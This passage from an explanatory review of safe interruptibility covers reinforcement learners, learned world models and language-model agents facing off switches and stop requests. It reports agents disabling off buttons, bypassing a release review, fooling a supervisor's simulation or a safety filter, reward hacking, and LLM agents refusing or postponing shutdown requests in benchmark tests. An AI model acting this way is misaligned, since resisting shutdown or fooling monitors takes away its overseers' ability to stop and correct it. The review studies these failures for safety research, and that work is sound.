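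The proofs assume that the learner tries every action in every state repeatedly, which it can't do if people always stop it in certain states, so θ must start below 1. One workable schedule is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is at most 1. If c is 1 and the logarithm is natural, the agent still disregards about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps, which would be undesirable in an emergency stop. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use similar schedules and point out that these allow for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step. A faster schedule may work in practice.

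An agent that learns as if interruptions never happen also has no reason to prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong discuss an agent that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. The two researchers want it not to resist, but also to leave its work in a state where the stop does little harm. A safely interruptible robot carrying a fragile box has no reason to put it down just before 2 a.m. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

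### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021) generalise these cases in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds to an ordinary MDP a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the learner's policy is π. The function takes the whole policy as input, so an intervention can depend on what the learner would do in other situations, as the strike depended on a published contract. The same function can represent a supervisor's veto, a worn-out motor or a robot that has damaged itself.

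In an ordinary MDP, several ways of defining the best policy give the same answer. Langlois and Everitt show that they come apart once something modifies the actions:

- *Reward maximisation* picks the policy with the highest total reward in practice. Evolution strategies, which try out many slightly different policies and keep shifting towards the ones that score well, pursue this objective. They take every modification into account.
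- *Bellman optimality* is the objective behind Q-learning. Its equations do not contain P_A, so the solution is the best policy for a world in which nobody modifies anything.
- *Policy value* is the objective behind Sarsa, and it can mean two things. Virtual Sarsa values the next state using an action from the learner's own policy, and it arrives at the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was executed. It allows for modifications in later steps but overlooks any modification of the action it is choosing now.

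Whether a learning method ignores interruptions depends on which next action it uses in its update. Leike and colleagues had put the difference down to whether an algorithm is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn the value of one policy while following another. Q-learning, which ignores interruptions, is off-policy, and Sarsa, which absorbs them, is not. But Virtual Sarsa also ignores interruptions, and it is not off-policy.

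Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on the warehouse with the off switch and on a second small gridworld from the same collection, where a bottle of whisky stands between the agent and its goal. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward, but afterwards random actions replace 90 per cent of the agent's own, and in this version they tend to lead away from the goal.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
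|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm did well on both tests. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa leave the off switch alone because they value the corridor as if nothing will stop them there. They also drink the whisky, because they value every later position as if they will still be able to walk straight to the goal. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies take account of both the drunken steps and the off switch, so they avoid the whisky but interfere with the switch.

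The whisky grid had eight cells, and the off-switch grid was not much bigger. Even in a grid this small, individual runs of Virtual Sarsa on the off-switch test sometimes switched between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. In a further test, REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy directly and keeps no action values, behaved differently from all four algorithms. Langlois and Everitt left its analysis to later work.

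Evolution strategies can also exploit the way an intervention depends on the whole policy. In one test, a supervisor first simulated the learner's policy, and evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in simulation but exploited a flawed reward in the real task. Langlois and Everitt also mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a learner found inputs that fooled a filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

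These results don't conflict with the earlier theorems about planners that resist shutdown, because an algorithm that ignores interruptions does not maximise the reward it receives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that maximises a single reward can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class, which includes ones with an off switch. Q-learning avoids this limit only by earning less than the maximum reward, as the booking system did when it kept using Port A.

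### What the designer writes in the log

Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get good behaviour in both the off-switch and whisky examples by choosing which action to log for each intervention. If the log contains the executed action, the intervention is an *action modification* and Q-learning ignores it. If the log contains the action the learner chose, the intervention becomes part of the environment's response to that action, a *state transition*, and Q-learning takes account of it. The designer should therefore log the executed action when a supervisor overrides the agent, and the chosen action when the agent stumbles after drinking the whisky.

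In the port example, the same algorithm can learn different values from the same events, depending on how the manager's override is logged. If the entry is "held the container, earned 20", Q-learning's value for unloading stays at 100. If the entry is "tried to unload, earned 20", that value falls towards 84, the value of Port A falls with it, and the system moves to Port B.

This choice is available only if the intervention depends on no part of the policy other than what it would do in the current state. A state transition cannot represent a supervisor who inspects the rest of the policy before deciding, because the same action in the same state could then have different results under different policies.

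The way a learner is stopped can determine, without anyone noticing, whether it absorbs or ignores interruptions. If a stop ends the run, Q-learning has no next state to value, so it learns that the action led to whatever reward came before the end. The original off-switch gridworld has a similar effect, since it holds the robot in place whatever action the robot picks. Leike and colleagues note that Orseau and Armstrong's remedy relies on overriding the robot's action instead.

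Current approaches to training robots with human help could either absorb interruptions or ignore them. *MILE* (2025) describes a method that records the robot's action at every step and, if a person has taken over, the person's action too. *UniIntervene++* (2026) lets automated controllers take over from a robot that is still learning, and keeps an off-policy update rule unchanged. That rule alone doesn't guarantee indifference to interruption, which also depends on which action the robot's designers store with each takeover.

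### A button pressed during training

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) show how much the effect of interruptions depends on when they happen. Their agent learns by Q-learning in a small gridworld. It earns 10 points for each step it spends in a blue cell and loses 1 for each step anywhere else. A simulated person walks around the grid and sometimes presses a red button, which moves the agent away from the blue cell by remote control until the person walks on. The agent can disable the button by going to it. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

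| When the person presses the button | Does the agent disable it? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 9,967 |
| Only after training | No | 5,655 |
| During training | Yes | 9,945 |

The agent earns 11 points fewer for each step outside the blue cell than for a step in it. By that measure, the interruptions after training kept the agent away for 392 extra steps, while disabling the button takes only 2. The agent that met no interruptions in training still didn't disable the button, because nothing in its training had given it a reason to go there. It may learn to do so if it keeps learning after the interruptions begin, since it would then be in the same position as the agent that learned to disable the button.

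A Q-learner does not always leave the button alone, although Orseau and Armstrong's proof might suggest that it would. The reason is again probably how the agent records events. It records being carried off under remote control as something that happened after its own action, so it learns that the blue cell is worth less while the button works.

Riedl and Harrison propose hiding the interruption from the learner. When someone presses the button, software disconnects the agent from its real sensors and motors and connects it to a simulated copy of its surroundings. The agent goes on collecting simulated rewards while a person steers the physical robot. Returning control is harder because the robot may now be far from its work, and the agent would learn from the trip back that interruptions reduce its reward. So a second copy of the agent, which no longer learns, drives the robot back to a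 place that earns the highest reward the agent has seen. The learning copy then takes over again.

With this arrangement the agent scored 9,967, the same as with no interruptions, and did not disable the button. But that score includes simulated work. The physical robot spent 263 of its 1,000 steps away from the blue cell or returning to it. When Riedl and Harrison returned control at once, without the second copy, the score fell to 9,758. The agent still did not disable the button in that layout, but once they moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for being outside the blue cell, it disabled the button every time.

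The remedy in effect keeps interruptions out of the agent's data, much as the simplest planner leaves strikes out of its model. It works only as long as the agent can't tell the simulated task from the real one. The agent may learn to avoid the button if the simulated task is harder, or to seek it if the simulated task is easier. A busy warehouse is much harder to simulate accurately than a grid, and Riedl and Harrison offer no proof that the method always works. They also assume that the agent cannot inspect or change the software that switches its inputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers meet a similar condition by building shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that it cannot tamper with.

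### Other learners, and memory

Even a learner that ignores its own interruptions can adapt to another learner's. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn rewards for going fast and lose some for driving too close together. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. Adam's controls still work, but he becomes too afraid to use them, even when there is snow on the road.

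This is prevention, since the car changes what Adam decides. Bob's car has no model of Adam, and its learning algorithm treats his braking as part of the environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the problem arises even when every learner uses Q-learning, if each one sees only its own actions. The problem goes away if each learner can see everyone's actions, or if they all receive a signal when any of them is interrupted and drop those steps from their data.

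If people interrupt whenever a particular outcome occurs, dropping the interrupted steps from the data makes that outcome look impossible. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that, given the state and the actions, the outcome of a step is independent of whether there was an interruption. An override made before the outcome is known can satisfy that condition. The condition fails if a manager steps in each time a container has been damaged, and a learner trained without those containers would conclude that damage never happens.

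The proofs about Q-learning also assume that the learner can see the full state and look up its value in a table. Many practical systems see only part of their surroundings and rely on a memory of recent events. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends Langlois and Everitt's process to such cases, using simulated drones. A pilot or a collision-avoidance system sometimes takes over temporarily from the learned policy. During the takeover, the policy's memory keeps updating from a flight path the policy did not choose, and the risk of a collision is higher after the policy regains control.

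Their remedy is the opposite of Riedl and Harrison's, because it gives the policy information about the interruption. Compared with a standard policy with memory, the best of three designs cut collisions after interruptions by 74 per cent and mission failures caused by interruptions by 69 per cent, without harming uninterrupted flights. The experiments tested interruptions only after training, so they don't show whether a drone that kept learning with this information would also learn to avoid takeovers. But they show that a policy with no reason to resist an interruption can still perform badly after it ends.

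### Training a robot to avoid being stopped

Many roboticists want learners to respond to interruptions. A person who hits the emergency stop is telling the robot that something is wrong, and a common approach is to train the robot so that she won't need to stop it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) examines what such training achieves. In the paper's example, a supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A method that trains only for fewer interventions produces a lander that is never stopped because it stays away from the ground, and so it never lands.

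How well the approach works depends on how much the interventions reveal. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, the robot can avoid being stopped only by doing the job properly. But if she stops only one kind of mistake, many useless policies also avoid being stopped. Pronovost and colleagues therefore give the robot a penalty of 1 for each stop and a second penalty for departing from an earlier policy that already does part of the task. In their experiments, this improved the robot's performance with a wide range of supervisors, including ones who rarely stepped in.

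The theory treats the supervisor's interruptions as chance events, with a fixed probability for each combination of state and action. A penalty on stops does not distinguish between a robot that needs fewer stops and one that has made the button harder to reach. Pulling the robot towards its earlier policy helps with this, provided that policy never learned to block the button. The lander had no button to block and flew up into the sky instead.

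## Models fitted to records of what people did

A system can also learn a model first and plan with it afterwards. Researchers fit this model, called a *world model*, to records of past situations, the actions somebody took in them and what happened next. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines the kind that planners need as a model p(next observation | history, action). This definition doesn't separate people from the rest of the world. If the staff at a yard gate stop lorries with slack straps, the records contain slack straps followed by stationary lorries. The model learns this pattern just as it learns that braking distances are longer on wet roads.

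Suppose the staff stop 30 per cent of lorries with slack straps, but only 10 per cent when a tarpaulin hides the straps. A model fitted to the records predicts that a tarpaulin makes a stop less likely. If the planner loses 80 for each stop, as in the freight job, covering the load is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. The planner therefore has an incentive to hide the straps, even though no designer put the staff into the model.

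In this case the model includes something people really do. A fitted model can also include a response that people don't make, or omit a real one.

### A response that does not exist

Suppose operators at the yard halt 40 per cent of lorry runs in bad weather and 5 per cent in good weather, whatever the lorry's speed. The weather is bad half the time. Drivers go slowly on 90 per cent of bad days and 10 per cent of good ones. The records list speeds and halts but not the weather.

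Nine out of ten slow runs therefore took place in bad weather, and nine out of ten fast runs in good weather. The shares of runs that operators halted are

slow: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 5% = 36.5%

fast: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%

But a planner that always drives fast will do so in all weather, so operators will halt 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5% of its runs. They will halt the same share if it always drives slowly. Suppose a finished run is worth 100, a halted one is worth 20, and driving fast costs 6 more in fuel.

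| Speed | Halts in the records | Halts if the planner chooses this speed | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 36.5% | 22.5% | 70.8 | 82 |
| Fast | 8.5% | 22.5% | 87.2 | 76 |

A planner that uses the records will speed up to prevent halts. It predicts a gain of 16.4 but loses 6. It also starts driving fast in bad weather, which the drivers mostly avoided, presumably for good reason.

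The mistake is to confuse conditioning with intervening. *Conditioning* means predicting an event after observing an action, and it gives P(halt | slow) = 36.5%. *Intervening* means predicting what would follow if the planner chose the action, and it gives P(halt | do(slow)) = 22.5%, in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The probabilities differ because a driver's choice to go slowly is a clue to the weather, whereas a speed the planner sets without regard to the weather is not.

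If the records did include the weather, the planner could work out the right answer by averaging over it:

P(halt | do(slow)) = Σ P(halt | slow, weather) × P(weather)

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) lists conditions under which records can be used to answer questions about interventions. *Consistency* requires that choosing to drive slowly has the same result as the slow driving in the records. *Conditional exchangeability* requires that, in any given weather, the drivers' choice of speed was unrelated to how likely a halt was. *Positivity* requires records of both speeds in both kinds of weather. If no driver went fast in bad weather, the formula for fast driving would contain an undefined term.

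Leaving out the weather can also hide a real response or make it appear reversed. Suppose operators dislike speeding and, whatever the weather, halt fast lorries 10 percentage points more often than slow ones. Driving fast then raises the chance of a halt from 22.5 to 32.5 per cent. But in the records, operators would have halted only 18.5 per cent of fast runs, against 36.5 per cent of slow ones, so speeding would still look like a way to avoid halts.

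More records of the same kind don't help. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) call ordinary ways of learning a model "fundamentally inconsistent" when something unobserved affects both the actions and their results. To correct for this, they use proxies, recorded variables that give some information about the unobserved one. For the lorries, a proxy might be whether the driver had the wipers on.

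Without data on the weather or a good proxy for it, the records give only a range for the chance of a halt. Half of all runs were fast, and operators halted 8.5 per cent of those, which is 4.25 per cent of the total. The number of slow runs they would have halted if the drivers had gone fast is unknown and could be anything from none to all of them, so the chance of a halt from always driving fast is between 4.25 and 54.25 per cent. For always driving slowly, the range is 18.25 to 68.25 per cent.

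One response is to plan for the worst case, as *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for learners whose demonstrators may have known things that the learner can't see. Its worst-case estimate never overstates the true chance of reaching a goal, and in maze-style tasks the method was more robust than methods that ignored the problem. This guarantee prevents overconfidence but doesn't always lead to the right choice. In the lorry example, the worst case is 14 points better for driving fast than for driving slowly. That difference is worth 11.2, which outweighs the fuel use, so a cautious planner would still speed up.

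### A response missing from the records

The opposite error occurs when the records come from one unchanging policy. Suppose that for ten years the importer has given the dockers two weeks' notice of night work, which costs 2 per job, and they have struck over 3 per cent of jobs. Without notice, they would strike over 15 per cent. The records contain no night job without notice, so a model fitted to them may well predict 3 per cent either way. Dropping the notice would then appear to save 2 per job, but it would actually lower the value of a job from 100 − 0.03 × 80 − 2 = 95.6 to 100 − 0.15 × 80 = 88.

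In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised economists for using statistical relations from past data to predict the effects of new government policies. He argued that those relations reflected decisions people had made while they expected the old policies to continue, so a change of policy could change the relations too. This objection, now known as the *Lucas critique*, is a reason to model what people want, because their aims are more likely than their habits to stay the same when policy changes.

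Learned world models have the same weakness even when no people are involved. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block into place. In expert demonstrations, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model can therefore predict the next position well from the current one by learning what the expert usually does, with little use of the action itself. When Nam and colleagues gave such a model other actions for an agent far from the block, its predictions changed too little. The model also did badly at a new task, Avoid-T, in which the agent has to move around the block.

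Their benchmark has eight such variations on four familiar tasks. Every position and every action appears in the training data, but many combinations of them are rare. Several kinds of world model failed, even when they were given the true positions of objects instead of images. The importer's planner has a harder problem, because it needs to predict a human response that isn't in its records at all.

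Once the planner drops the notice, it generates new records. *Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that change what they predict when somebody acts on them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced a framework for it in machine learning. Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model, and ℓ for the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on a case z. The *performative risk* is

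PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

As in performative reinforcement learning, changing θ also changes the data, which ordinary training treats as fixed. The usual remedy is to retrain on new data from time to time. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining converges to a *performatively stable* model, which is the best fit to the data its own use produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of ordinary learning algorithms also converges to such a model.

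A stable model may still have learned nothing about how people respond. If the importer retrains its model only on jobs since it dropped the notice, the model will predict that 15 per cent of jobs lead to a strike, with or without notice. This prediction is accurate for every job the planner now runs. The model values a job with notice at 86 and one without at 88, so the planner continues to give no notice. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) has an example in which the stable model is the same however strongly people react, and another in which methods for finding a stable model lead to the one with the highest performative risk. Keeping the old records in the training data would help the importer, since strikes rose when the notice stopped, although something else could have changed at the same time.

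The formula also allows a predictor to improve its score by changing what people do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish *learning*, in which the predictor fits the data better, from *steering*, in which it changes the data. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, describe how an internet platform could seem to predict its users better by pushing their behavior towards its predictions. For example, a stress-reduction app might buy the platform's predictions of which users are at high risk. The app is meant to lower those users' stress, but the platform can reduce its error by making the high-risk predictions come true.

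A system scored only on how accurately it forecasts strikes has a similar incentive to influence dockers. If the chance of a strike is 20 per cent, the best forecast has an average squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Cutting the chance to 5 per cent or raising it to 95 per cent would reduce the error to 0.0475, so the system would gain as much from provoking strikes as from preventing them.

### Replaying last year's demand

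Some systems avoid the problem of limited records by assuming that people don't respond to the plan. In 2022, Madeka and colleagues introduced DirectBackprop, a method for deciding how much stock to buy. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) applies it to several classic stock problems, including perishable goods and a choice between two suppliers. The method runs a candidate ordering policy on the recorded demand for each product. Because the formulas for stock and profit are known, it can calculate how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would have changed the total profit. It adjusts the parameters accordingly and runs the policy again on the same records.

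This works if demand is exogenous, as in the earlier stockroom example. Maggiar and colleagues apply the assumption to uncensored demand, which includes customers who found the shelf empty, because sales depend on stock. They also treat purchase costs as exogenous, and prices if the firm doesn't set them. Sinclair and colleagues point out that such replays avoid the gaps in coverage that affect most learning from past data. Liang and colleagues prove that a learner in this setting doesn't need to experiment. If it always chooses whatever looks best so far, its average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero. They also show that this guarantee fails if the learner doesn't know how its actions affect the stock or the rewards.

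Suppose the importer's shop stocks 60 sofas every week, and customers want 40 in half of the weeks and 60 in the other half. Each sale earns 10, and each sofa in stock costs 6 a week. Stocking 60 earns an average of 500 − 360 = 140 a week. In a replay, stocking 40 earns 400 − 240 = 160, so the planner cuts the stock.

But the shop now turns customers away every other week, and some of them stop coming. If demand falls by a quarter, to 30 or 45 sofas, a stock of 40 sells 35 on average and earns only 350 − 240 = 110. The planner replays the new records, finds that stocking 30 would earn 120, and cuts the stock again. Each cut is the best choice given the latest records, but it drives more customers away.

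A supplier's reactions cause the same problem. If a policy orders from a second supplier only in emergencies, a replay would assume that this supplier delivers as promptly as it did when it had regular orders. The supplier may instead serve the importer last or cancel the order.

Maggiar and colleagues report that Madeka's method succeeded in experiments at Amazon. A trial with real customers is better evidence than a replay because the customers can react, though they may not leave until after the trial ends. As with strikes at fixed odds, a planner that assumes exogenous demand has no reason to keep customers happy or to manipulate them.

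### Predicting what other drivers will do

Self-driving cars have to account for how people react to them, as the earlier merging examples showed. Their predictors usually learn from recorded traffic and can differ in how they treat the car's own plan.

The simplest predictor ignores the plan, and *conditional* prediction adds it as an input. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the equivalent of 18 years of continuous driving. During training, they usually gave it the path one vehicle later took as the plan, and it predicted the paths of the surrounding vehicles. Adding this input reduced the average distance between predicted and actual positions, weighted by the probability of each prediction, from 3.486 to 3.142 on more than 8 million pairs of vehicles. When the plan entered the network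 only at its last stage, the error was 3.469, so adding the plan as an input can have almost no effect on accuracy.

A 10 per cent improvement does not necessarily show that the network has learned how drivers respond. Tolstaya and colleagues describe two cars in parallel lanes that slow down together because a traffic light has changed. Neither driver is reacting to the other, but the model can't distinguish this from a case where one is. A planner using the model might therefore predict that braking will make the other car brake too.

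Their measure of how much two vehicles interact is the mutual information between the vehicles' future paths, or how much knowing one path helps to predict the other. This is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which driver influenced the other. It also doesn't show whether either driver influenced the other at all.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that a predictor should treat the plan as an intervention. They simulate a robot car and a human-driven car, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5, so the robot would normally give way. Instead, it plans to accelerate hard to 10. The conditional model predicts that the human always yields and that the cars never collide. When the robot carried out the plan in simulation, the human sometimes didn't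 yield, and often started to brake much later than predicted.

The conditional model predicts wrongly because its training data come from traffic in which both drivers are human. A human driver in the slower car accelerates like that only if the other driver is already giving way, so the acceleration is good evidence that she has yielded, but the robot will accelerate whatever she does. Using the conditional model amounts to assuming that she knows the robot's plan in advance, when she can only react to what she has seen so far.

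Tang and colleagues give an example at a roundabout where the probability that the human yields is 100 per cent under the conditional prediction and 70 per cent under the interventional one. With the payoffs from the earlier merging example, going ahead would appear to be worth 100 under the conditional prediction, but its true expected value would be 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50, while waiting is worth 70.

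Tang and colleagues then examined Trajectron++, an existing predictor, on real traffic. One of its inputs summarised the robot's whole plan, so where the robot would be in six seconds could affect what the model predicted for other vehicles in the first two. Including the plan improved the model's score, which was based on the probability it gave to what actually happened, by 13.4 per cent compared with ignoring the plan. When they blocked the input that summarised the whole plan, the improvement was only 4.84 per cent, although errors in distance hardly changed. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from knowledge of the future that no real driver has. Models with this fault will tend to score better in tests on recorded traffic, because the recorded drivers were reacting to one another.

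They acknowledge that blocking the input is only a first step. It stops the model from using later parts of the plan to predict earlier reactions. But if both cars slow for the same traffic light, and the robot's car slows a moment earlier, the model may still learn that the robot's car caused the other to slow.

Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, built a planner around a predictor that works in half-second steps. At each step they replace the robot car's predicted movement with its planned one, and the other vehicles then respond to what has happened so far. They call this exact conditioning, but by Tang and colleagues' definitions it is an intervention, because the plan never changes what the model infers about the other drivers' earlier behaviour. In simulations based on real driving logs, Distelzweig and colleagues compared this predictor with two that ignore the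 plan. One was the same network without the plan as an input, and the other assumed that every vehicle keeps its present velocity.

| Prediction | Score on 30 lane changes | Score on a general set of hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the plan | 89.07 | 85.35 |
| Learned, ignores the plan | 84.71 | 85.49 |
| Constant velocity | 85.28 | 84.11 |

Modelling the response helped when the car needed other vehicles to make room, but made almost no difference on the general set. Thirty lane changes is a small sample, and those vehicles were simulated, so the result doesn't show that real drivers would respond as the model predicts.

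Another of their experiments shows that optimizing a plan against learned reactions can make it less safe. To save time, the system predicts the other vehicles' reactions to only five rough plans, then refines each plan without updating its prediction. A penalty normally keeps the refined plan close to the rough one. Without the penalty, the planner relied on reactions that the model had predicted for a different plan. The car made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time from collision fell by 6.3 points on the hard cases and 6.7 on the lane changes.

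### Testing a learned model for human responses

To find out whether a learned model contains a human response, we can hold the situation fixed, vary the action and see whether the predicted interruption changes. For example, we could give the haulier's model the same lorry, load and time of day at two speeds and compare the predicted chances of a halt. Nam and colleagues did something similar when they changed the actions in Push-T. If the prediction changes, a planner that uses the model can take the effect of speed on halts into account when choosing a speed.

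The test shows what the model predicts, which may not be what people would do. The model fitted to the lorry records would give 36.5 and 8.5 per cent, as if the operators responded to speed. The model of night work might give 3 per cent with or without notice, as if notice made no difference to the dockers. The test can hold fixed only the model's inputs, which don't include the weather. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that past data record outcomes only for the actions somebody took. Claims about other actions need further assumptions, supported where possible by experiments or interactive simulation.

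Predicting behaviour without the planner in the scene has a similar drawback. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) measures a car's influence on other vehicles by comparing predictions of what they would do with and without it. But the car is present throughout training and testing, so the prediction without it can't be checked against recorded behaviour.

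A changed prediction also doesn't show that a person is involved, because a model would give the same numbers if a sensor closed the gate automatically. An earlier test for agents was whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects, which can't be determined from records in which those effects never changed.

The haulier could learn more by tossing a coin to set the speed on each of 200 runs. If speed has the effect that the records suggest, operators will halt about 37 of every 100 slow runs and 9 of every 100 fast ones. If it has no effect, they will halt 22 or 23 of every 100 at either speed. With a coin toss, speed doesn't depend on the weather, so this comparison works even if nobody records the weather. However, some lorries would go out fast on bad days, which may be too dangerous, and 200 runs would probably be too few to show a rare reaction.

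Even a safe and much larger experiment of this kind would show only how operators respond to single runs. They might let an occasional fast lorry through, but ban the haulier from the yard once all its lorries were speeding.

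## How language-model agents treat people and limits that stop them

The systems described so far model interruption using a designer's assumptions or data about their task. Agents built on large language models learn about interruption mostly from human writing. A *large language model* learns to continue text by training on vast amounts of it, and an agent is a program that lets the model act by running the commands it writes and returning the results to it as text. Nobody specifies the probability of an interruption or whether to treat it as chance or as someone's choice.

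Suppose the importer hands its bookings to a language-model agent and later wants it to stop. The agent might treat a message that the month's budget is nearly used up as a limit to work within. It might treat a message that the manager wants all work to stop as an order to obey, and a message from an unknown address claiming that the customer has cancelled as a rival's trick to ignore. Changing "strike" to "storm" made no difference to a planner that ranks policies by probabilities and rewards. But a language-model agent has little else besides the wording to base its decision on, so a change of wording could change what it does.

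Researchers can't look up the agent's model of interruption in a table, so they mostly infer it from behaviour, which is limited evidence. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose whether to keep running or stop. It counts a choice to keep running as resembling self-preservation, but says this doesn't show the model has any such objective, motive or intention.

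### The off switch, with and without an explanation

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave two language models a text version of the warehouse with the random off switch. The description covered the layout and mechanics but not safety. Each model wrote out its whole route before the robot moved.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the 12-step route by the disabling button in all three baseline conditions. In one, it had only an instruction to navigate efficiently; in another, it was also told to reason step by step; and in the third, it could revise its own instructions after seeing its rewards. Its median score in each condition was 38, the score for the button route, while going straight to the goal scores 42.

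Judging by Gallego's round-by-round averages, a frozen run scored 0 instead of about −100, but the button route would still be the better way for a planner to get a high score. Claude had taken a detour to disable an interruption that happened purely by chance.

Gallego also tried adding a warning whenever the robot stepped on the button, which indicated only that the move was dangerous. Claude switched to the direct route after one round of three attempts. In the rule it wrote for itself, it described the button as a hazard and the interruption tile as safe. In a later version, it attributed runs that ended before the first step to the environment. Claude had learned to avoid the button, but nothing in the rule suggests it had learned that somebody might want to stop the robot.

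The sample is small, with three repeats of three rounds and three attempts per round, and the scores leave out interrupted runs. In the final rounds of the three baselines, the reported warnings add up to about 15 button presses in 27 attempts. The other dozen attempts are puzzling, because a robot that reaches a working button first should never freeze. Claude's remark about runs that ended before the first step suggests that some interruptions came before the robot could reach the button.

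The results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash are harder to interpret. It rarely pressed the button, but its median scores were only 13 or 14, possibly because it navigated badly. It may instead have walked straight down the corridor in some runs and often frozen in others, if the frozen runs were included in its average despite the stated method. For example, one direct run scoring 42 and two frozen runs scoring 0 average 14.

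In Gallego's office version of the test, an agent can send software for a review that has a 50 per cent chance of halting its release, or bypass the review. With fixed instructions, both models bypassed the review in every attempt of the final round. Gemini had mostly left the button alone, yet it avoided a review that was no more likely to stop it than the tile was. The two tasks differ in too many ways to attribute this to the wording alone. When Claude could revise its instructions based on its rewards, it never bypassed the review in the final round, even without warnings.

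Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used the same warehouse, but their prompts did little more than show the grid, identify the agent and list the available moves. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden measure, which counts only uninterrupted runs. That is close to the best possible score, but the reward it actually received averaged −1.64. Both numbers fit a robot that walks straight to the goal, scores about 42 if it gets through and loses about 50 if it freezes.

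Qwen looked safe only because it misread the grid and treated the interruption tile, marked "I", as an item to collect. When the tile froze it, Qwen concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Like the planner whose model leaves out strikes, it didn't account for interruption and so had no reason to prevent it. If the prompt had explained the tile, Qwen might have gone to the button as Claude did.

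### Six ways of telling an agent to stop

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested how agents respond to different kinds of stop. They took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done by typing commands) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). They inserted a request to stop partway through each record and asked a model to respond. With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten insertion points per task or session, they ran 63,000 tests.

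The agent could stop, postpone stopping or refuse to stop. It could also first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. On average across models, 0.8 per cent of responses did not comply on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Rates differed widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three.

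In a smaller set of runs, the request arrived as plain text and the agent could not check who had sent it. The table gives the percentage of responses that did not comply with each request, with and without the signature check. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and a token budget caps how many it may use.

| Request | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, with check | SWE-chat, with check |
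|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget 95 per cent used | 20.6 | 31.1 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Scheduled shutdown | 6.3 | 22.5 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Plain request to stop now | 6.0 | 23.7 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Production incident | 2.9 | 18.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Task cancelled | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
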